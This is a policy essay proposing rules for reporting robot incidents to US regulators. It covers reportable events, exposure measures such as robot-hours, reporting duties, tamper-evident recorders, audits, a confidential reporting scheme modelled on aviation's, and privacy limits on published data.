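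Planned help, such as a lesson in folding towels, isn't a failure, but it should still be counted because companies can too easily label help as planned, as Cruise's reports showed. Timestamps solve most of this problem. An operator's session counts as planned only if it was on the schedule before the robot began the task.

A company could also describe remote driving as assistance. Regulators should use the log of commands, not the operator's job title, to tell the two apart. Any command that sets the position or speed of a joint, hand or foot counts as driving, and so does a stream of movement commands sent more than once every 5 seconds. For example, an operator who marks a new point every 2 metres for a robot walking at 1 metre per second is driving, because that is one command every 2 seconds.

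Managers could hide dangerous interventions simply by discouraging workers from marking them. Letting workers send their marks directly to the authority would make this harder.

### Five events

These five events test the definitions. The first four are invented, and the last is based on a real case.

| Event | Individual report? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A remote operator breaks a glass while emptying a dishwasher, with nobody nearby | No | Nobody was in the fall zone and the damage was under $250 |
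| A cautious worker stops a robot that is 4 metres from a colleague and walking toward him at 1 metre per second | No, unless she marks it as dangerous | Contact was 4 seconds away |
| A robot drops to its knees as someone comes round a corner | No | The maker had declared kneeling a protective pose |
| A robot helps a man out of bed, and he finds a bruise on his arm the next day | Yes, if the force was above the limit or the robot has no reading | He had asked for the contact, so only the force matters |
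| A robot nearly headbutts a spectator, and nobody steps in | No | There was no contact, fall or intervention |

The broken glass would still appear in the totals as remote driving. If a barefoot child had been standing beside the dishwasher, the company would have to report the breakage and state that a person was controlling the hand.

The worker's stop would count as an ordinary emergency stop. The definitions don't require her employer to decide whether she was overcautious or had noticed that the robot was not slowing down, and she loses nothing by acting early. A company could game the definitions by telling its staff to step in sooner, which would lower the number of dangerous interventions and raise the total number of stops. This would be fairly harmless, because people would be further from the robot when it stopped.

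The bruise is the least certain case. An old man may bruise from a grip that a younger person would hardly notice, and the ISO limits were written for workplaces. If the robot recorded a force just below the limit, the company would not have to report the bruise, although several such complaints about the same model should worry its engineers.

The near headbutt in the table comes from AlterNet's *A robot nearly headbutted a festival spectator in China*, with the added assumption that nobody intervened. Under these definitions, the company would therefore have nothing to report. Requiring a report whenever a robot came within two seconds of touching someone would cover this case, but it would also require reports of routine actions, such as handing someone a cup of tea.

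## How robot reports should be counted, checked and published

A report of 50 interventions means little until the company also reports how much its robots worked. A warehouse robot may be switched on all day but spend most of that time waiting, so the choice of hours can change its rate tenfold:

50 ÷ 10,000 powered hours = 5 per 1,000 hours

50 ÷ 1,000 working hours = 50 per 1,000 hours

Both rates are correct, and a company free to choose would publish the lower one. The rule therefore has to specify the measure of exposure as strictly as it specifies the events. The arrangements below, like the list of reportable events, are only a proposal.

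### Which hours to count

| Measure | Most useful for | How a company could inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Hours switched on | Fires and battery faults | Leave idle robots on overnight |
| Hours moving | Falls and failures to stop | Let robots pace about between jobs |
| Hours moving near people | Injuries and forceful contact | Make the person detector oversensitive |
| Tasks attempted | Dropped loads and interventions | Split one job into many small tasks |

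The hours a robot spends moving should be the main measure, because its joints and wheels record them and they exclude most of the waiting. Hours near people would suit injuries better, but a robot that fails to detect people would record too few of those hours. Tasks are even harder to count consistently, since one company might count a basket of laundry as one task and another might count every shirt.

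The BMW trial shows how far the measures can diverge even for one simple job. Figure's robots ran for 1,250 hours, but at the target of 84 seconds a cycle, their roughly 30,000 cycles would have taken:

30,000 × 84 seconds = 700 hours

The robots presumably spent the other 550 hours waiting or working below the target speed. If people had stepped in 50 times, the rate would have been 40 per 1,000 hours of runtime, 71 per 1,000 hours at the target speed, or 1.7 per 1,000 cycles.

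Shipments are a much worse substitute. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of robotics company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids were installed in 2025 but only a few thousand were working. Most of the rest went to entertainment. If 2,000 were working, dividing their accidents by all 20,000 would understate their accident rate by a factor of ten.

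Even a careful study cannot estimate an incident rate without an exposure figure. *Robotic stapler use* found 109 reports of complications with a surgical device but could not estimate a complication rate, because nobody knew how often surgeons had used the device.

### What a small fleet can prove

Suppose a regulator wants evidence that a home robot injures someone less than once in 100,000 hours. By the 3/*N* rule, the company needs 300,000 hours without an injury. If each robot works two hours a day, the time this takes depends on the size of the fleet:

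10,000 robots: 300,000 ÷ 20,000 hours a day = 15 days

20 robots: 300,000 ÷ 40 hours a day = 7,500 days, or about 20 years

At the pace of the BMW trial, Figure's two robots would have needed about 220 years.

A regulator can learn little about a small company's injury rate from either a good record or a single accident, because the company's robots work too few hours. If twenty robots work a total of 14,600 hours in a year and there is one injury, the rate is 6.8 per 100,000 hours, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 38. The regulator should investigate the injury but wait until the fleet is larger before judging the rate. It could also pool data from several small fleets that use the same robot hand or control software.

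Frequent software updates create a different problem for large fleets. If a company updates its 10,000 robots every two weeks, each version runs for only 280,000 hours in total before the next one replaces it. A low injury rate can also still mean many injuries. At one per 100,000 hours, those 10,000 robots would injure about 73 people a year.

### Who reports, and to whom

People in San Francisco can hire a humanoid robot from Tau Robotics to clean their home for $30 an hour while remote operators supervise it, according to KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots*. If the robot hurt a child, the family would know about the injury, the operator might have seen it on video, and whoever wrote the control software might be the only one who could explain why it happened.

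Making all of them report would produce duplicates. Earlier versions of the federal crash order required several companies to report the same crash, but NHTSA dropped this in 2025 except where the companies have different information. A robot rule could also avoid duplicates by giving the main duty to report to the company best able to retrieve the robot's data, which will often be the maker. Agility Robotics, for example, offers its robots as a service, and customers manage them through its cloud platform.

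| Party | Duty |
|---|---|
| Maker or rental company | File the report and the monthly totals |
| Employer | Tell the maker within 24 hours and keep reporting injuries to OSHA |
| Software supplier | Give the maker the relevant logs, and file separately if it disagrees with the report |
| Remote-operation contractor | Tell the maker the same day and keep the operator's commands |
| Importer | Take on the maker's duties if the maker has no US office |
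| Household | None |

Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots* (2026) reports that the US restrictions on foreign-made robots could speed up a shift to AI that runs on the robot itself. This would be good for privacy, but makers might receive less data and no longer learn of an accident automatically. The robot would have to store a record of the accident and give its owner a simple way to send it.

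OSHA is the obvious agency to receive reports from workplaces and CPSC from homes, but some accidents fit neither agency well. A hired robot might injure a resident or a cleaner in the same house, and only the cleaner is at work. A festival visitor kicked by a dancing robot is not an employee, and may not count as a consumer using a product. Companies should therefore file one form on one website, and the agencies can decide which of them investigates. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) identifies the lack of reporting templates as one of the central gaps in AI incident reporting.

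CPSC may not have enough staff to handle the reports. Its budget request for 2026 covered 459 full-time staff, down from about 545 in 2024, according to Mondaq's *CPSC notification requirements recalls and recent enforcement actions*. But the early workload might be modest. The agency expects manufacturers to send it 5,045 responses a year through its public complaint database, according to PolicyRisk's *Keep Reporting Faulty Toasters* (2026), and the fleet of 10,000 robots above would add 73 injury reports. If injuries were 100 times as frequent, the reports would outnumber those responses, but the agency would then have a good reason to ask for more staff.

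Ingold suggests either a lead agency or a new "National Robotics Safety Board". A board could build expertise that neither agency has, but Ingold also considers new federal frameworks unlikely in the near term. The leadership of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) seems to agree. In a speech to toy makers, Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman reminded companies making AI toys of their existing duty to report harm and opposed rules that exceed the agency's current authority. A shared form would be easier to achieve than a new board, although requiring companies to report every injury would probably still need new legislation.

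Local governments may want the data sooner. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the supervisors of San Mateo County, south of San Francisco, voted unanimously for a plan to require permits for commercial humanoid robots. The proposal described in Palo Alto Daily Post's *County supervisor wants to regulate humanoid robots* (2026) would require applicants to show that their robots have no "patterns of catastrophic failure". A county with a few dozen robots could hardly check this without a national record of incidents.

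### What surgical-robot reports missed

Makers of surgical robots have long had to report deaths, injuries and malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, analysed 10,624 events from 2000 to 2013, a dataset that *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* still describes as the most comprehensive of its kind. Manufacturers and distributors had filed about 98% of the reports. The events included 8,061 malfunctions in about 1.75 million operations:

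8,061 ÷ 1,745,000 ≈ 0.46%

Hospitals that published their own studies found malfunctions in 3% of operations on average, more than six times as many. Some of the gap may come from small faults that the hospitals noted but nobody had to report. Under-reporting is still a likely cause, because the manufacturer can learn of many faults only if the surgical team mentions them.

The labels were unreliable too. In 160 cases, the description mentioned a patient's injury but the event was labeled a "malfunction" or "other". Counting injuries by label would have missed about one in ten.

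Changes in reporting also distorted the trend. Reports of broken instruments rose suddenly after mid-2012, which Alemzadeh and colleagues link to a change in the manufacturer's reporting practices and to publicity about the robots' safety. But the rate of injuries and deaths stayed at around 83 per 100,000 operations from 2007 onward. The number of operations also came from the manufacturer, and for some years the researchers had to read it off charts in investor presentations.

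One study compared the FDA's files with other databases and found 245 reported deaths and injuries over nearly 12 years, plus eight cases in which reporting had fallen short, according to KFF Health News' *As Robot-Assisted Surgery Expands, Are Patients And Providers Getting Enough Information?*. In five of the eight, nobody had filed a report. This method can find only cases that were recorded elsewhere, so eight is a minimum.

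Incidents with surgical robots should be easy for companies to report, because trained professionals watch every operation and hospitals keep detailed records. Homes have neither, so a rule for home robots that relied on company reports alone would probably miss more incidents.

### Ways to check a report

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident recorder | Altered or deleted data | Anything the sensors did not register |
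| Audit of a sample of logs | Recorded events that the company did not report | Events missing from the logs |
| Hospital and insurance records | Injuries that the maker left out or never heard of | Near misses, and injuries where nobody wrote "robot" |
| Reports from workers and customers | Near misses and pressure to stay silent | Events that people overlook or are afraid to mention |

The best-developed design for a recorder is the "ethical black box", a robot's equivalent of an aircraft flight recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for it. The box stores the robot's sensor readings, the commands sent to its motors, what the motors did and, ideally, the reasons for the robot's decisions. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so the box can't disturb the robot's work. When the memory is full, new records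 overwrite the oldest.

The draft would need several changes before a regulator could rely on it. Nearly all the operating data are optional, so a box could comply while storing little more than the time. The draft has no standard field for who was in control, although manufacturers can add their own. Each record carries a checksum, a short code calculated from its contents. The type used is designed to detect accidental damage rather than fraud, and anyone who altered a record could calculate a new code.

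A stronger version would give each record a cryptographic code computed from its contents and the previous record's code. Changing one record would change every later code. If the robot sent its latest code to the regulator each night, the company could not secretly change earlier records. A typical code is 32 bytes and reveals nothing about the home. But the codes would not prove that the sensors were right. NHTSA rejected cryptographic ledgers for cars as outside the scope of its reporting order, so a robot rule would need to include the recorder from the start.

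The recorder must also keep data long enough. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that a flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours, while a car's may hold as little as 30 seconds. Thirty seconds would be useless for an old man who notices a bruise the next day. Suppose a robot has 50 joints and stores the commanded and actual position of each one 100 times a second, at 4 bytes per value:

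50 × 2 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 bytes per second

At two hours a day, a month of data takes about 8.6 gigabytes, which fits easily on a cheap memory card. Force readings would add to this, but video would make long storage expensive and intrusive.

Working out why a robot reached for a pan takes more than a record of its joint positions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which deals with AI systems that carry out tasks for their users, recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the system used. For a robot, these records would include the instruction it received and the software version that interpreted it.

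Investigators will still need witnesses. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged an accident involving a volunteer wearing a powered upper-body frame. Other volunteers interviewed the people involved and compared their accounts with the black-box data. Because the accident was staged, the exercise can't show how well the method works when a company's lawyers are involved.

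Audits don't have to be large. Suppose a company wrongly failed to report 5% of its emergency stops. An auditor who checked 60 stops at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

Audits also make penalties more effective. If leaving out an accident saves a company $100,000 and the chance of discovery is 1 in 20, the fine has to exceed $2 million for reporting it to be cheaper on average. If audits raise the chance to 1 in 4, a fine above $400,000 is enough, and a start-up is more likely to survive it. Companies that correct a report before anyone finds the mistake should pay much less, or they will have a reason to keep quiet.

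If hospital and workers' compensation forms had a box for robot involvement, the regulator could look for a company report with the same date and place.

### What aviation gains by protecting reporters

In October 1974, a United Airlines flight had a close call that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, United shared the warning only inside the company. AOPA, the US private pilots' association, says United reported it but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) didn't know what to do with the information. The TWA crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board (NASA, 2021).

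The Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected such warnings since 1976. Pilots, mechanics and controllers send their reports to NASA, the US space agency, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts may phone for details, then remove the names and destroy the original. The FAA is not allowed to try to find out who sent a report. It also waives fines and licence suspensions for people who report an unintentional violation within 10 days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes, or anyone with another violation in the previous five years.

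By the end of 2023 the system had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Many of the fixes were small. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway. The promise of secrecy seems to have held. There had been no breach in more than 34 years, according to an FAA circular quoted in AOPA's *NASA reports*.

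The flight safety reports that NASA collects can't be used to measure how safe flying is, because people choose whether to send them. Reading them also takes skilled staff. An older InvestigateWest article reported that NASA fully processed only about 20% of them and that funding had been flat since 1997.

A similar scheme for robots would be the best way to collect near misses that no sensor threshold catches, such as the near headbutt at the festival. Remote operators, warehouse workers, technicians and families could report them. The protection would have to be different, because a pilot fears losing a licence, which the FAA can promise not to take, while a warehouse worker is more likely to fear losing her job. She needs secrecy from her employer and a legal ban on retaliation. Secrecy is harder to guarantee when only three people work near the robot, so analysts might have to wait for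 several similar reports before sending an alert.

An agency that doesn't fine robot companies, perhaps NASA or the US standards institute, NIST, should run the confidential reporting scheme. A company should not be able to use the scheme to avoid its own duty to report. If a worker confidentially reports a broken arm, the company still has to file its own report.

### What to publish, and what to leave in the home

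| Information | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Time and place | Exact time and address | Month, state and type of place |
| Robot | Serial number, model and software version | Model and software version |
| Who was in control | Yes | Yes |
| What happened | Full account, with motion and force data | Plain account without names |
| Hours, tasks and interventions | Monthly totals for each model | The same totals |
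| Video from a home | After a serious injury, with consent or a court order | Never |
| Sound, floor plans, face or voice data, daily routines | Never | Never |

The form should have one narrative box for a plain account, which the company can't mark as confidential, and another for technical details, which it can. This would prevent a repeat of Tesla's blacked-out reports without exposing a company's sensor data. For household products, Congress would also have to relax the limits on what CPSC may publish about a named company.

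A report can still identify a family after names are removed. If only four robots of one model are in use in a small state, neighbours could easily work out which family had the accident. When a state has fewer than 100 robots of a model in use, the regulator could publish a larger region instead of the state. A daily log of one robot's hours near people would also show a burglar when the house was empty, so the regulator could publish exposure data as monthly totals for the whole fleet.

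Much of the data can stay on the robot. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends processing data locally where possible, keeping it only briefly and showing clearly when the robot is listening or recording. It also proposes that care teams track a few simple measures, including near misses and the time a robot takes to recover from a fault, and review them with caregivers. Investigators need data to be kept for longer, so the robot could delete video after a day, keep joint and force data for a month, and save both if it detects a hard contact or somebody presses a button.

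A person injured by a robot should be able to get a copy of its motion and force data, even if someone else owns the robot. Otherwise, a cleaner injured by her employer's robot would have to ask her employer for the evidence.

### Small companies and the case for waiting

Filing reports would cost a small company fairly little. Suppose a start-up with 20 robots has ten reportable events a year and files 12 monthly totals. At two hours for each filing and NHTSA's labour cost of about $126 an hour:

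(10 + 12) × 2 × $126 ≈ $5,500 a year

Building the recorder and the software that recognises reportable events would cost much more. A regulator could help by supplying free software for the form and letting small fleets file their totals twice a year. Small companies should still report every injury, because their robots have had the least testing.

Revenue would be a poor basis for exempting small companies. Agility had revenue of $174,362 in the first half of 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies, but the deal that took it public in November raised about $465 million. Robot-hours are a better basis because they reflect how many people the robots could hurt.

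The best argument for waiting is that nobody knows yet what household robots will do. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at UC Berkeley, told KQED that robots able to do practical tasks are at least ten years away and that humanoids have very poor motor skills. The BMW trial suggests that this forecast is too pessimistic for factories. In homes, poor motor skills are a reason to collect reports, because clumsy robots are more likely to drop things. California's experience supports waiting more strongly, because its disengagement rule kept a poor measure in place for 12 years.

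An expiry date, like the one on NHTSA's crash order, would reduce that risk. Starting while fleets are small also keeps the number of reports low and gives the regulator a baseline that it could not reconstruct later.

Voluntary reporting would cost less and let companies try different measures. It works well for near misses in aviation, where the person reporting gains protection. Companies that publish their own failures gain much less, so they tend to be selective. According to heise's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s*, Figure disclosed that its robots' forearm electronics had failed during the BMW trial and that it had redesigned them. That was useful to other engineers, but Figure did not publish the number of interventions.

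A mandate could therefore begin with injuries, fires, failures to stop and hours moving, which are the hardest to justify keeping secret. Companies would report these from the first robot they placed with a customer. The other events and the intervention totals could become mandatory once a company had 1,000 robots in use. The whole rule could expire after three years unless the regulator showed what it had learned from the reports.
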